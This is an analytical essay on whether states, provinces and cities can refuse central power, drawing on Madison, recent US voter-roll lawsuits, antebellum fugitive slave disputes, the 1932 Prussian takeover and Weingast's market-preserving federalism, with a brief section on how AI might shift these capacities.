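# Can States, Provinces and Cities Still Resist Central Capture in the Age of AI?

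## What a province or city needs in order to refuse the centre

In July 2025 the US Department of Justice asked Delaware for its complete voter list, including Social Security numbers and home addresses, and state officials refused. The department sued the state's elections commissioner that December. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit, as WHYY reported in *Judge rejects feds' attempt to obtain Delaware's private voting data*.

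A subnational government is any government below the national one that has its own officials, such as that of a province, a region, a city or a state like Delaware. Such governments have sometimes stopped the national government (the centre) from taking powers that nobody gave it, but they have often failed. Political theorists have argued since at least the eighteenth century about why some succeed and others fail. National governments and a few companies now hold most of the chips, data and skilled staff behind the most capable artificial intelligence systems, so a province that depends on them may find it harder to refuse the centre.

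### Where the powers come from

In a federation, a constitution divides authority between the centre and the member units, and neither side can change the division alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes this entrenchment as typical of federations, and adds that voters elect both levels directly and that both act directly on citizens. The United States, Germany and India are federations. A unitary state keeps final authority in one place, usually the national legislature. It may devolve power, as the British Parliament did when it set up a parliament for Scotland, but the legislature can take that power back by ordinary law.

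Constitutional autonomy means powers that the centre cannot lawfully withdraw on its own, and delegated autonomy means powers that the centre granted and can lawfully narrow or withdraw. Delaware's role in running elections rests on the US Constitution, although Congress may regulate some of it. Cities are usually in a weaker position because, even in a federation, most of them hold delegated powers, often from their own state or province. A mayor who wants to defy the centre may therefore have to overcome the governor's opposition first.

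The line between the two is sharp on paper, but in practice a federal court usually decides what the constitution means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many scholars detect a centralizing tendency in such courts. A federation's origin also affects how much power the centre has. Independent states that joined together, as in the United States and Switzerland, tended to limit the centre's powers, while unitary states that devolved power to keep restless regions inside, as in India, Belgium and Spain, tended to leave the centre broad room to act.

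### Overreach and capture, veto and refusal

Central capture occurs when a person, party or company gains control of the centre and uses it to remove the checks that could later dislodge them. It is worse than overreach, which is a single unlawful act by the centre.

The voter-roll demands look like overreach so far, because the courts have worked as a means of correction. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) counts suits against 30 states and the District of Columbia since September 2025. By mid-October 2026, judges had issued final rulings in 26 of them and thrown out the vast majority. President Trump appointed eight of the 26 judges. CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit, the first appeals court to rule, sided with Michigan.

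Those courts would not have been available under capture. *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2024) describes how capture usually happens today. A leader wins a reasonably free election, then extends control over the judiciary, the press and the running of elections. No single step has to look fatal, and a series of overreaches can add up to capture before anyone is sure it has happened.

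The legal scholars Huq and Clopton (2026), in *Agonistic Federalism*, describe American politics moving in that direction. They argue that national and state coalitions now fight to lock up the power to decide, on top of winning particular policies. Their starkest case comes from Minnesota, where federal immigration agents shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Federal agencies then blocked state and local investigations and, it seems, opened none of their own. A wrongful shooting would be an unlawful act that a prosecutor can pursue. Blocking every investigation takes away the means of finding out whether it was wrongful. (Both scholars have advised state and local governments on legal questions of this kind, as they disclose.)

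A veto stops the centre from acting. George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Provinces can hold that position when their governments sit in an upper house. Refusal is weaker, because it only withholds local help, and the centre may still act with its own staff, money and information. Delaware, for example, could not forbid the Justice Department to look for noncitizen voters, but it could decline to supply the list.

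Most resistance by provinces and cities is of this weaker sort, and it can come from governments with little autonomy. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken call it "the power of the servant" in *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009). Washington relies on states to run many of its programmes. The state officials who run them know the work from inside and answer to local voters as well as to federal agencies. Some states, for instance, carried out the Patriot Act, the 2001 antiterrorism law, but refused to enforce the parts they thought unconstitutional.

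American courts apply an anti-commandeering rule, under which the federal government may not order state officials to carry out its programmes. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken suggest that courts should favour commandeering instead, because a state made to carry out federal programmes gets more chances to dissent from within. That may be right for ordinary policy disputes, but it is a poor defence against capture, because the state has leverage only while the federal government cannot find someone else to do the work.

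### Madison's argument

The classic argument that the states are a barrier against central power comes from two newspaper essays James Madison wrote in early 1788, when New Yorkers were deciding whether to ratify the proposed Constitution. He was trying to calm people who feared the new central government, so he had good reason to make the states look strong.

Madison begins *Federalist No. 46* by arguing that people will be loyal first to their state governments, because those governments fill more offices, look after more of everyday life and employ more of their friends and relatives.

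A province or city also needs its own officials. When a state adopts a popular measure that the centre dislikes, local officials carry it out at once, and the centre can undo it only by steps that it will hesitate to take. When the centre adopts a measure that a state dislikes, federal officers face a population that will not co-operate, a hostile governor and obstructive state laws. According to Madison, this resistance would cause difficulties in any state and serious ones in a large state, and the centre would hardly be willing to face it from several neighbouring states that agreed.

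Encroachments on the authority of the states as such would be "signals of general alarm" and would rouse every state. The states would write to one another and draw up joint plans of resistance.

The states could back the plans with force. Madison estimated that no country could maintain a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. A militia of nearly half a million citizens, under officers appointed by the states, would have outnumbered that army by roughly seventeen to one or more.

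Eight days later, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison described a structure in which the people divide the power they surrender between two governments, and each government divides its share among separate branches. (Hamilton also claimed this essay, but editors credit it to Madison on internal evidence.) This gives the people's rights a "double security", because the two governments check each other and each also checks itself. For any check to work, officeholders need the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist, and they should depend as little as possible on their rivals for appointment or pay. Madison sets these rules for the branches of one government, but they are easy to extend to a state and the centre.

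In short, he argued that if the centre depends enough on the people, that dependence will restrain it. If it does not, it will lack the people's confidence, and the states, which have that confidence, will defeat its schemes.

Some of Madison's premises are weaker now. He allowed that loyalty might shift to the centre if the centre governed better. *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* points out that he also wrote before modern political parties existed. A governor from the president's party may well side with the president against the governor's own office. The militia's successor, the National Guard, now answers to both the governor and the president. In 2025 President Trump mobilized 2,000 Guard troops and then 700 Marines for Los Angeles, while California's governor and the city's mayor condemned the move. The dilemma also omits the case in which half the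 people trust the centre and half fear it.

The part of the argument that still holds is that officials can decline to help and governments can warn one another. Later theorists, especially the political scientist Barry Weingast, have tried to specify when leaders at the centre would respect the states' powers out of self-interest, without the threat of a militia.

### The five capacities

Madison's essays and the recent work on backsliding together suggest that a subnational government needs five capacities to refuse the centre, and that the centre has a way of removing each.

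| Capacity | What it consists of | How the centre can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A power that courts recognize, so that refusal is lawful | Amend the constitution, repeal the grant, or win a ruling that reads it narrowly |
| Independent mandate | Leaders who owe their posts to local voters | Appoint governors, dismiss elected ones, disqualify or prosecute candidates |
| Own revenue | Taxes and fees that can pay the staff through a long dispute | Take over the tax base and attach conditions to the money it sends back |
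| Own officials and police | People who take their orders and their pay from the subnational government | Put them under national command, or send in national staff to replace them |
| Working communications and information | The ability to know what is happening and to reach residents and other governments | Shut down networks, seize records, or stop supplying data |

*Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* lists similar capacities (fiscal policy, police and justice, the administration of elections) and doubts that any one of them is decisive. They depend on one another. Madison thought that judges who relied on the legislature for their salaries would be independent in name only, and the same is true of an elected governor if the capital pays the police.

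None of these losses requires a constitutional amendment, and the methods Huq and Clopton catalogue leave the legal text unchanged. On revenue, they describe how the Department of Agriculture cut off money for child nutrition programmes in Maine after the state let two transgender children compete in a sporting event. The administration demanded that the governor apologise before it would restore the funds. Other methods target mandates and officials. Federal agents arrested New York City's elected comptroller as he escorted a noncitizen to an immigration hearing, and the Justice Department warned that it would charge state and local officials who acted against federal preferences on immigration.

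Their weather example concerns information. States have long left forecasting to the National Weather Service because it is cheaper to do nationally. The service's parent agency then lost about 15 percent of its staff, and when tornadoes struck Kentucky in May 2025, weather offices could not maintain round-the-clock coverage. Kentucky had voted for Trump, so this is better evidence of dependence than of punishment. But a state that relies on the centre for tornado warnings has given up part of the fifth capacity, even if it has no dispute with the centre.

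Even a government with all five can lose if it stands alone. The centre can punish one refuser to deter the rest, and each government has some reason to wait for a neighbour to refuse first. States responded unevenly in the voter-roll dispute. Eighteen fully cooperated with the Justice Department, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, so the centre got a good part of what it wanted without a fight. A judge in Washington later struck down the plan to check the lists against federal immigration databases, and her ruling covers the files the department already held. An advocacy group and individual voters had brought that case, so voters in the cooperating states owed their protection to them rather than to their own governments.

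The states that refused helped one another, if only indirectly. A judge in Oregon found that courts could no longer trust the department's word, and other courts said the same. Party control matters as much as courage. States run by the opposition have a motive to refuse, though they may struggle to act together. Where the ruling party controls most of the states, their formal powers do little to restrain the centre. This may partly explain why statistical comparisons have found no general tendency for federalism to prevent backsliding.

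### Riker's objection

A government strong enough to refuse a tyrant at the centre can also oppress its own residents. The political scientist William Riker wrote in 1964 that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism". Southern states had used their control of police, courts and elections to keep Black citizens from voting, and their autonomy shielded them from correction. Those powers are much the same as the capacities in the table.

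In its later suits over voter rolls, the Justice Department relied on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960. A federal judge in Washington recalled in one of the cases that Congress passed that provision after state election officials had spent two years destroying or withholding records that would have proved discrimination against Black voters. Officials who refuse to give the federal government their voting records may be protecting voters or hiding discrimination against them, and outsiders cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

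In *The Federalist 51*, Madison warns that the smaller the territory, the more easily an oppressive majority can form. He predicts that if Rhode Island were left to itself, majorities would oppress others so often that the state's own factions would call for an outside power to stop it. His remedy was a large republic with many competing interests. A federation can also let the centre protect minorities from their own province, but this helps only if the centre is less likely than the province to abuse its power, which is not true of a captured centre.

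Riker's remark is too sweeping as a verdict on federalism, since northern states used the same kind of autonomy to shelter people who had escaped from slavery. But it does show that subnational power is not good in itself. The power that lets a state harbour an authoritarian enclave may also protect the country from an autocrat at the centre, and no constitution has granted states only the power to do the second.

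### What AI might change

None of these disputes depended on capable AI, so its effect can only be inferred from how refusal works. Refusal works because the centre needs something the subnational government holds, whether staff, records or residents' cooperation. The question is which of the five capacities AI might weaken by reducing that need, and which it might strengthen.

A province's officials and police seem the most exposed to AI. If software lets the centre inspect, assess and enforce with few people on the ground, their refusal hinders it less. Madison assumed that force takes people when he put the largest possible army at one soldier per hundred inhabitants, and automation makes that assumption less safe. The province could lose revenue if taxable value gathers in a few firms beyond its reach. Its information could suffer if it rents its models and compute (the specialized chips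 and data centres on which AI runs) from a supplier that the centre controls or can pressure. Its legal authority is at risk where national law displaces state law on AI, which American lawyers call preemption. The effect on its independent mandate is harder to judge, since AI neither elects nor dismisses a governor, though it may make it easier to watch or sway the people who do.

AI could also help provinces and cities resist the centre. A small state's lawyers could get through far more documents, a city could check the centre's figures for itself, and several governments could prepare a joint response in days. Open-weight models matter for this because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and no supplier can switch them off.

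In the voter-roll cases, the Justice Department already had federal databases and a system for matching names against them, but it lacked the voter lists, which state officials kept. According to the Washington judge, the matching had also contributed to US citizens being struck from the rolls in their home states. Better software might reduce such errors, but the department would still need the states' records.

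## Two historical tests: northern American states before 1861 and German states in 1932–34

Before the Civil War, slaveholders who followed an escaped person into a free state faced much the same problem as the Justice Department did with the voter rolls. The national government supported them, but the state controlled the constables, the jails and most of the judges. Northern states withheld the help of these officials and the use of their jails for almost twenty years, with some success. In Germany, Prussia had a far stronger police force than any of those states, but its ministers gave up their offices in a single day in July 1932.

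### Prigg and the personal liberty laws

The US Constitution required free states to give up people who had fled slavery elsewhere, but it did not name the officials responsible. A federal law of 1793 left much of the enforcement to the states. Many northern states passed personal liberty laws, which punished kidnapping and gave Black residents some legal protection against seizure.

In 1837 a slave catcher named Edward Prigg took Margaret Morgan and her children from Pennsylvania to Maryland. He lacked the certificate required by the 1793 fugitive slave law, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*. Pennsylvania convicted him of kidnapping, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* in 1842. Justice Joseph Story held that states could not interfere with recapture but had no duty to lend their officers to it. The second principle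 survives in the modern anti-commandeering rule. If the federal government had too few agents, Story wrote, Congress could create more.

Massachusetts took up the offer in 1843. Its law, reproduced in Teaching Legal History's *An Act Further to Protect Personal Liberty*, barred state judges from granting certificates under the 1793 law. It also barred sheriffs, constables and jailers from arresting or holding anyone as a fugitive slave, or using any state, county or town building to do it. An officer who disobeyed risked a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in jail. The act put no duty on federal officers and gave no one a right to resist them.

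Congress answered with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which handed fugitive cases to US commissioners, part-time federal officers who already dealt with bail, affidavits and crimes such as mail robbery. A commissioner earned $10 for sending a person into slavery and $5 for a release, and the accused could not testify. Senator James Mason of Virginia, who introduced the bill, had wanted one to three commissioners in every northern county. In *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, Wingert (2023) found from newspapers and court files that only about forty commissioners ever handled a fugitive case. The federal government had 26,274 civilian employees, roughly three-quarters of them in the post office.

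The commissioners were also local men. They had no salary, so most practised law or ran for office, and they needed their neighbours' goodwill. One in Detroit stood to lose money and reputation, so he turned away a Tennessee slaveholder. Another, in Columbus, Ohio, locked his office and rode out of town, later claiming that he had gone to inspect some land. Richard McAllister of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, enforced the law as its framers wanted, sending fifteen people into slavery by the end of 1852. His church ostracized him, his practice went bankrupt, activists nearly burned down his house, and he resigned.

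### What refusal cost the slaveholders, and what it achieved

For half a century historians took their figures from Stanley Campbell's *The Slave Catchers* (1968), which lists 332 people. Pinsker (2018), in *After 1850*, points out that the list mixes federal hearings with cases in which slaveholders simply seized someone. Campbell counted 191 people who had federal hearings and 157 whom officials sent back. Wingert removed double counts and state-court cases and counted 135 people, of whom federal officers sent 107 (79 percent) into slavery.

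The high rate covers only people whom officers had already caught, though Campbell concluded from it that commissioners had enforced the law faithfully. Historians estimate that 1,000 to 3,000 people escaped each year, so federal officers returned about one in a hundred, or fewer. Counting private seizures would raise that figure somewhat. Pinsker estimates that people who reached free soil were at least ten times more likely to stay free than to go back. That ratio is partly guesswork, because he extrapolates from about 1,250 successful escapes documented in activists' records in New York, Boston and Philadelphia.

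Many slaveholders did not go north to recover people who had escaped, because it was too expensive. One Virginian spent $1,450 in 1850 to recover two people, whom he then sold for $1,500. Committees of activists, most of them led by Black northerners, watched the federal offices around the clock and sent for lawyers when they saw an arrest. At least two-thirds of the accused had a lawyer, although the Fugitive Slave Act gave them no right to one. In Indianapolis, a commissioner adjourned John Freeman's case for nine weeks and then released him.

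The national government could still win a case if it was willing to pay. When federal officers seized Anthony Burns in Boston in 1854, the mayor first told his police not to help the marshal but later committed both the police and the state militia, according to Famous Trials' *The Surrender of Anthony Burns*, and Burns was sent back to Virginia. The Liberator's *Cost of Burns’ Rendition*, an 1854 newspaper report, put the cost of extra police and troops alone at nearly $27,000. Long Road to Justice's *Anthony Burns and the Fugitive Slave Act* gives a cost of $40,000 and a force of 2,000 soldiers and marines. The lower figure leaves out ordinary expenses such as officers' fees, which may explain part of the gap. New England held no formal hearings after that, according to Pinsker.

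It is hard to say how much credit the state laws deserve. They denied federal officers the use of jails and the official help of constables, which left those officers exposed. But much of the other resistance came from activists, lawyers and juries, who might have acted without the laws. The laws also did not end all local cooperation. In Harrisburg and Philadelphia, commissioners worked with local constables, some of them off duty, and four aggressive commissioners accounted for half of all renditions in the country.

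### Ableman v. Booth

In the 1850s several states went beyond withholding help and began to obstruct enforcement of the federal fugitive slave acts. Massachusetts passed a new act in 1855, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Massachusetts Personal Liberty Act*. It let state judges issue a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a prisoner before a court and justify the detention. The slaveholder had to prove every disputed fact by two credible witnesses or equivalent evidence. Nobody who held a state office could issue a warrant under the federal acts, so a federal commissioner who also held a state post had to choose between the two roles.

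Elsewhere activists took federal officers to state courts. Pennsylvania officials arrested the same three deputy marshals four times in nine months for assaulting a man who had escaped them. In 1857 Ohio officers jailed federal marshals who had come to arrest residents of Mechanicsburg for helping a fugitive, Addison White. Governor Salmon Chase and President James Buchanan settled that dispute privately. Both sides dropped their charges, and the townspeople agreed to buy White's freedom from his owner.

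Wisconsin went furthest in resisting the Fugitive Slave Act. In 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee broke into a jail and freed Joshua Glover, whom federal officers had seized as a fugitive slave. The officers then arrested a newspaper editor, Sherman Booth, for his part in the rescue. Wisconsin's supreme court ordered Booth's release and ruled the act unconstitutional because it gave judicial powers to commissioners and denied the accused a jury. A federal court still convicted him, and Wisconsin's court ordered his release again. The state court also refused to send its record to the U.S. Supreme Court for review.

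Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court in 1859, reversed both orders. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ableman v. Booth* (2020), he reasoned that the federal government was a separate sovereign, so a state court could no more free its prisoners than those of a foreign country. He also argued that if each state could overrule federal courts, the meaning of federal law would vary from state to state. *Prigg* had let states withhold their own officers from enforcing the fugitive slave laws, but *Ableman* denied them any power to block the federal officers who enforced those laws instead.

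The textbook *American Constitutionalism* records that Wisconsin's legislature passed a resolution nullifying the decision. Federal marshals rearrested Booth in March 1860, and armed supporters freed him that summer. He spoke at a Lincoln campaign rally and taunted federal officers in the street before they caught him again in October. Taney's ruling gave the marshals the legal right to hold Booth, but the marshal in charge admitted that he could not recapture him for the time being because most local people opposed it.

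The law stayed in force until June 1864 despite northern refusal to comply, and that refusal did nothing for the millions still enslaved in the South. It also helped to break up the Union. Wingert argues that the secessionists learned from the 1850s that even a friendly national government could not make northern communities comply. Georgia's secession convention called that government "impotent" to protect slaveholders' rights. The Confederates then wrote a constitution that forbade any state to legislate against slavery. The fugitive dispute was only one cause of secession, and Lincoln's election was the immediate one. But one of the secessionists' main complaints was that northern states had too many rights, so it is odd to see them as champions of states' rights.

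Southern states also used these tools. South Carolina jailed free Black sailors whose ships docked at Charleston, and continued after a Supreme Court justice declared the practice unconstitutional in 1823. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in paratroopers. A year later the Supreme Court cited *Ableman*, a decision that had protected slave catchers, when it told Arkansas to obey its desegregation rulings.

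### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia held about three-fifths of Germany's people, and Social Democrats had led its government for most of the years since the First World War. The state had more than 50,000 police, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the national army to 100,000 soldiers. By Madison's reasoning, a force of that size should have made the national government hesitate.

However, the government lost its majority in the state election of April 1932. The Nazis became the largest party, and they and the Communists together held more than half the seats. Shortly before the vote, the outgoing parliament had changed its rules so that a new prime minister needed an absolute majority. No candidate could get one, so the old cabinet under Otto Braun stayed on as a caretaker. The change kept the Nazis out of office, but it also left Prussia with ministers the voters had rejected. Braun,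 ill and exhausted, went on leave in June.

Franz von Papen, the conservative chancellor, governed by presidential decree and wanted to remove the Social Democrats from power in Prussia. In June he lifted a ban on the Nazi stormtroopers, and street fighting grew worse. On 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, left 18 people dead. Papen cited the disorder as proof that the Prussian government could not keep order.

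On the morning of 20 July, Papen called three Prussian ministers to the chancellery. He told them that President Hindenburg had signed a decree under Article 48 of the constitution, which gave the president emergency powers. The decree made Papen commissioner for Prussia and let him dismiss its ministers. Another decree put Berlin and the surrounding province under army command. Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, replied that he would yield only to force. Soldiers arrested Berlin's police chief and two senior colleagues. That evening the new police chief arrived at Severing's ministry with two officers, and Severing left.

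He and his colleagues had considered fighting but expected to lose. The army had heavier weapons, and nobody knew how many policemen would fire on soldiers or how many secretly favoured the Nazis. A general strike had defeated a right-wing coup in Berlin in 1920, but in 1932 more than five million Germans were unemployed, and union leaders doubted that their members would walk out. A national election was eleven days away, and the Social Democrats told their supporters to respond to Papen by voting against him.

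The legal form of the order also mattered. The leaders of the 1920 coup had no legal authority, and civil servants refused to serve them. Papen acted in the name of an elected president and under an article of the constitution, so any policeman who resisted would have looked like the rebel. Historians still disagree about whether Severing should have fought. His surrender left the police intact for Papen's successors. A defence would probably have failed, but it might still have made the next takeover harder.

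### What the court ruled, and how the states' autonomy ended

Prussia sued before the constitutional court in Leipzig, and Bavaria and Baden joined the case because they feared the same treatment. The court refused to suspend the decree while it heard the case. On 25 October it ruled that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the nation, so the president had no ground to punish it. But it accepted that the danger to public order justified a temporary transfer of the ministers' powers to a commissioner.

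The ruling rejected part of Papen's legal case but left him nearly everything he had taken, including the police and the administration. He had already had three months to replace senior officials. Braun's cabinet kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the upper house in which the state governments sat.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian interior ministry, which controlled the police, without having to defeat anyone. A decree of 6 February stripped Braun's cabinet of the powers the court had left it. Later that month Göring enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary police, mostly from the stormtroopers and the SS.

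The Nazis took control of the other states in March. A decree issued after the Reichstag fire let the national government take over any state that failed to restore order. Nazi activists created disorder, which the national government then cited as its reason for installing commissioners. Bavaria's government rejected a Nazi ultimatum on 9 March and lost control of its police the same day.

The legislation came afterwards. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A law of 31 March reshaped most state parliaments to match the latest national vote, and a law of 7 April created governors who could dismiss state governments. On 30 January 1934 the Law for the Reconstruction of the Reich abolished the state parliaments and transferred the states' sovereign powers to the national government. The government abolished the Reichsrat two weeks later. By then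 Nazis ran all the states, so the states had no means of objecting.

### The two cases against the five capacities

| Capacity | Northern states, 1842–1860 | Prussia, July 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A right to withhold help, but none to free federal prisoners | Broad powers of its own, subject to the president's emergency powers |
| Independent mandate | Elected governments, with growing local support for refusal | A caretaker cabinet that had lost its majority |
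| Own revenue | State and local taxes | Some taxes, but heavy dependence on a share of national ones |
| Own officials and police | Scattered sheriffs, constables and jailers, some of whom helped slave catchers | A large force under one minister |
| Communications and information | Newspapers and activists' networks | Party newspapers, while Papen had the radio |

The Prussian case broadly supports the view that police and legal authority are not enough without a secure mandate and the will to act, but Prussia's legal authority was weaker than it looked. Article 48 gave the president a plausible claim, and the court accepted most of it. The ministers' will also depended on their mandate, because it is hard to order policemen to risk their lives for a cabinet that has just lost an election.

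Resistance also required different things in the two cases. A Massachusetts sheriff refused by staying at home, at little risk to himself, while Severing's police would have had to fight an army. The antebellum federal government was tiny, whereas Papen could draw on a modern state. With so many differences, two cases cannot show how much the mandate mattered on its own.

How the states organized their officials probably mattered too. No single office in Ohio or Massachusetts controlled the constables, jurors and lawyers who obstructed slave catchers, so the federal government had to overcome them one town at a time. Prussia's police took their orders from one minister, and they obeyed his successor when Papen replaced him.

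## Weingast's market-preserving federalism

Weingast argued that owners' freedom to move their money can restrain government. This restraint does not require anyone to fight, whereas Severing left his ministry in 1932 because he expected to lose a fight with the army. Weingast's theory is about economic growth, so it bears only indirectly on resistance to central capture.

Weingast starts from the problem that markets need a state strong enough to enforce contracts and protect property, but a state that strong can also confiscate the property. A ruler may promise not to, but he can break the promise after owners have invested. Owners who foresee this invest less, so even an honest ruler loses investment if he cannot bind himself. In *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, Weingast distinguishes such promises from credible commitments, which a government makes only when it is able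 to keep its word and has an interest in doing so. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that the right kind of federalism can give a government that interest.

### The five conditions

Weingast calls this kind market-preserving federalism. It is an ideal type, and few federations come close to it. Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1995), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*, define it by five conditions:

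1. Hierarchy with delineated authority: there are several levels of government, and each is autonomous within its own defined sphere.
2. Subnational autonomy: subnational governments have primary authority over the economy in their own territory.
3. A common market: the national government has the authority to police it and to keep goods, labour and capital moving across internal borders.
4. Hard budget constraints: governments share little revenue and face limits on borrowing, so each bears the cost of its own decisions.
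5. Institutionalized authority: the division of powers is durable, and the national government cannot change it on its own or under pressure from the subnational governments.

Hierarchy is enough to make a system federal, but it does not protect markets without the other four conditions. How a country officially describes itself does not matter. Argentina, Brazil and India all had federal constitutions in the mid-1990s, yet Montinola and colleagues judged that each lacked subnational autonomy and institutionalized authority.

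### How the threat of exit disciplines a province

Suppose ten firms operate in province A, and each makes a profit of $10 million a year. A and its neighbour B both tax profits at 20 percent, so A collects $20 million and each firm keeps $8 million. A's governor then raises the rate to 60 percent. If every firm stays, A's revenue triples to $60 million. But a firm that stays now keeps $4 million a year, while one that moves to B keeps $8 million. If moving costs $10 million, the firm recovers that in two and a half years. Once seven firms have left, A collects $18 million from the other three, less than it collected before the increase.

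The governor could impose a smaller increase without driving firms away. If firms will move only when they can recover the cost within five years, A can take up to $2 million a year more from each firm than B does, which puts A's maximum rate at 40 percent. The protection therefore depends on how cheaply capital can move. A mine cannot move, so its owner gets almost no protection.

The example also shows what goes wrong when a condition is missing. If A can stop firms from taking their equipment across the border, there is no common market and the 60 percent rate brings in the full $60 million. If the centre sets the same rate everywhere, the provinces lack autonomy and a firm gains nothing by moving from A to B. If nobody has defined which government may tax profits, the centre can add a levy on top of B's, and a firm can no longer tell from B's low rate how much tax it will pay.

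Soft budgets do harm by hiding the revenue a state loses when firms leave. If the central government covers the state's deficit, the governor can drive firms away and still pay his staff. According to Weingast's *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (2007), Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s went through hyperinflation after their states spent without limit and the federal government bailed them out.

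Without institutionalized authority, B can offer low taxes only until the centre objects. Mexico's president had the power to remove state governors, and Carlos Salinas removed more than half of them during his term from 1988 to 1994. A governor whom the president can remove has good reason to ask him before competing with other states.

Sharing revenue can weaken competition even when every government balances its books. Suppose that 20 provinces put all their taxes into a national pool and divide it equally. If A builds a port that raises tax revenue by $20 million, A pays for the whole port and gets $1 million of the new revenue. Careaga and Weingast called this the "fiscal law of 1/n", where n is the number of provinces. Weingast collected estimates of how much of each extra unit of revenue governments actually kept:

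| Governments | Share of extra revenue they kept |
|---|---|
| US states, 19th century | About 100 percent |
| Chinese provinces, 1981–92 | 89 percent |
| Mexican states, 1995 | 23.3 percent |
| Indian states | 20–30 percent |
| Russian cities | 10 percent |

The ranking roughly fits the theory, since the two fast growers are at the top. But there are only five cases, and they differ in much more than their tax rules. The Russian figure is also for cities, and regional governments cut grants to those cities as local revenue rose. Weingast noted that nobody had studied these incentives systematically, and he doubted that they alone could explain long-term growth.

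### England, the United States and China

In his 1995 article, Weingast argued that federalism was fundamental to the economic rise of England in the eighteenth century and the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth. England was never formally a federation, but local authorities did much of the governing. Manufacturers who found an old town's guild rules too strict could set up in a place like Manchester, which had no guilds. Weingast later added the Dutch Republic and claimed that for the past three centuries the richest country in the world has almost always been federal. This claim rests on only three countries, and England counts only if one accepts that it was a federation in practice.

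The United States fits the conditions better. Its constitution created a common market when the states were raising trade barriers against one another. States kept the revenue that growth brought in, and Weingast thinks this is why they created a competitive banking industry, while modern Mexico ended up with a few protected banks. However, the property that American federalism protected included enslaved people, and the five conditions don't rule that out.

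China is a harder test because it had no independent courts, no democracy and no secure private property, but its economy grew by about 9 percent a year for fifteen years after reform began in the late 1970s. Montinola and colleagues checked China against each condition and found that it met most of them, with some large gaps.

The provinces had gained real economic authority. By 1985 centrally controlled enterprises produced only 20 percent of state industry's output, down from nearly half in 1978. The provinces also had a reason to use this authority well, because under contracts that began in 1980, each agreed to send the centre a set sum or share of its revenue for several years and kept the rest. Under the 1988–93 contracts, 19 of 35 provinces and cities kept everything they raised above the agreed amount.

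Budget constraints varied by level of government. Provincial and county governments could press the local branches of state banks for loans, which fed inflation. Township and village governments could not, and they had no power to shut out competitors. In 1989, about three million of their enterprises went bankrupt or were taken over by other township and village enterprises, while the state bailed out almost all of its own loss-making firms. By the end of 1993, township and village enterprises produced 30 percent of China's industrial output.

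The common market was the weakest point. After Jiangxi province freed its pig trade in 1985, farmers sold to richer neighbours such as Guangdong, and pork became expensive to supply in Jiangxi's cities. The province put tax offices on its border, and many counties and townships then opened their own to collect the same charge. Pig production fell sharply. A prefecture in neighbouring Hunan withdrew similar border taxes after 1988, when the central government let it adopt some of Guangdong's reforms. It earned far more from the trade that followed than the tax offices had ever collected.

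The evidence on institutionalized authority comes mainly from the aftermath of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Premier Li Peng tried to take investment and financial powers back from the provinces. The governor of Guangdong refused, many other governors followed him, and the attempt failed. Montinola and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. Rich provinces had left much of their wealth with households and firms, where the centre could not easily seize it. Local posts had become so profitable that officials in Guangdong no longer wanted promotion. The market economy had also grown too large for the centre to monitor.

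This durability had limits. The centre still controlled the army and appointed and dismissed senior provincial officials. It later halved the share of enterprise taxes that local governments could keep, and many of them turned from promoting industry to developing land. Their response supports Weingast's claim that officials pursue whatever brings in revenue. But the cut also shows that the centre could change the terms when it wanted to, which the fifth condition is supposed to prevent.

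### Do politicians want what investors want?

In *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997), Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman made the best-known criticism of the theory, which is that it pays too little attention to what politicians want. A governor may gain more from protecting an inefficient local steelworks, whose owner funds his campaign, than from attracting ten new firms whose benefits will arrive after he has left office. The risk that capital will move elsewhere deters him only if the lost revenue would hurt him personally.

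Weingast does not assume that politicians are benevolent either. In *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* he treats every regime as trying to stay in power, often through policies that make the country poorer. His answer to the incentive problem is that almost any goal costs money. An official who wants to build schools and one who wants to reward his cousins both prefer a larger budget, so both have a reason to encourage local growth if they can keep the revenue it brings.

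That is a fair reply, but politicians need a party's nomination as well as revenue. Weingast accepts that where national leaders dominate the parties, as they did in Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), they can make local leaders agree to changes that weaken local government. Where local leaders dominate, as in Brazil in the late 1990s, they can force the central government to pay local debts. He thinks decentralization is safest where neither side controls the parties, but admits that this only raises the question of where such party systems come from.

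### Did decentralization cause China's growth?

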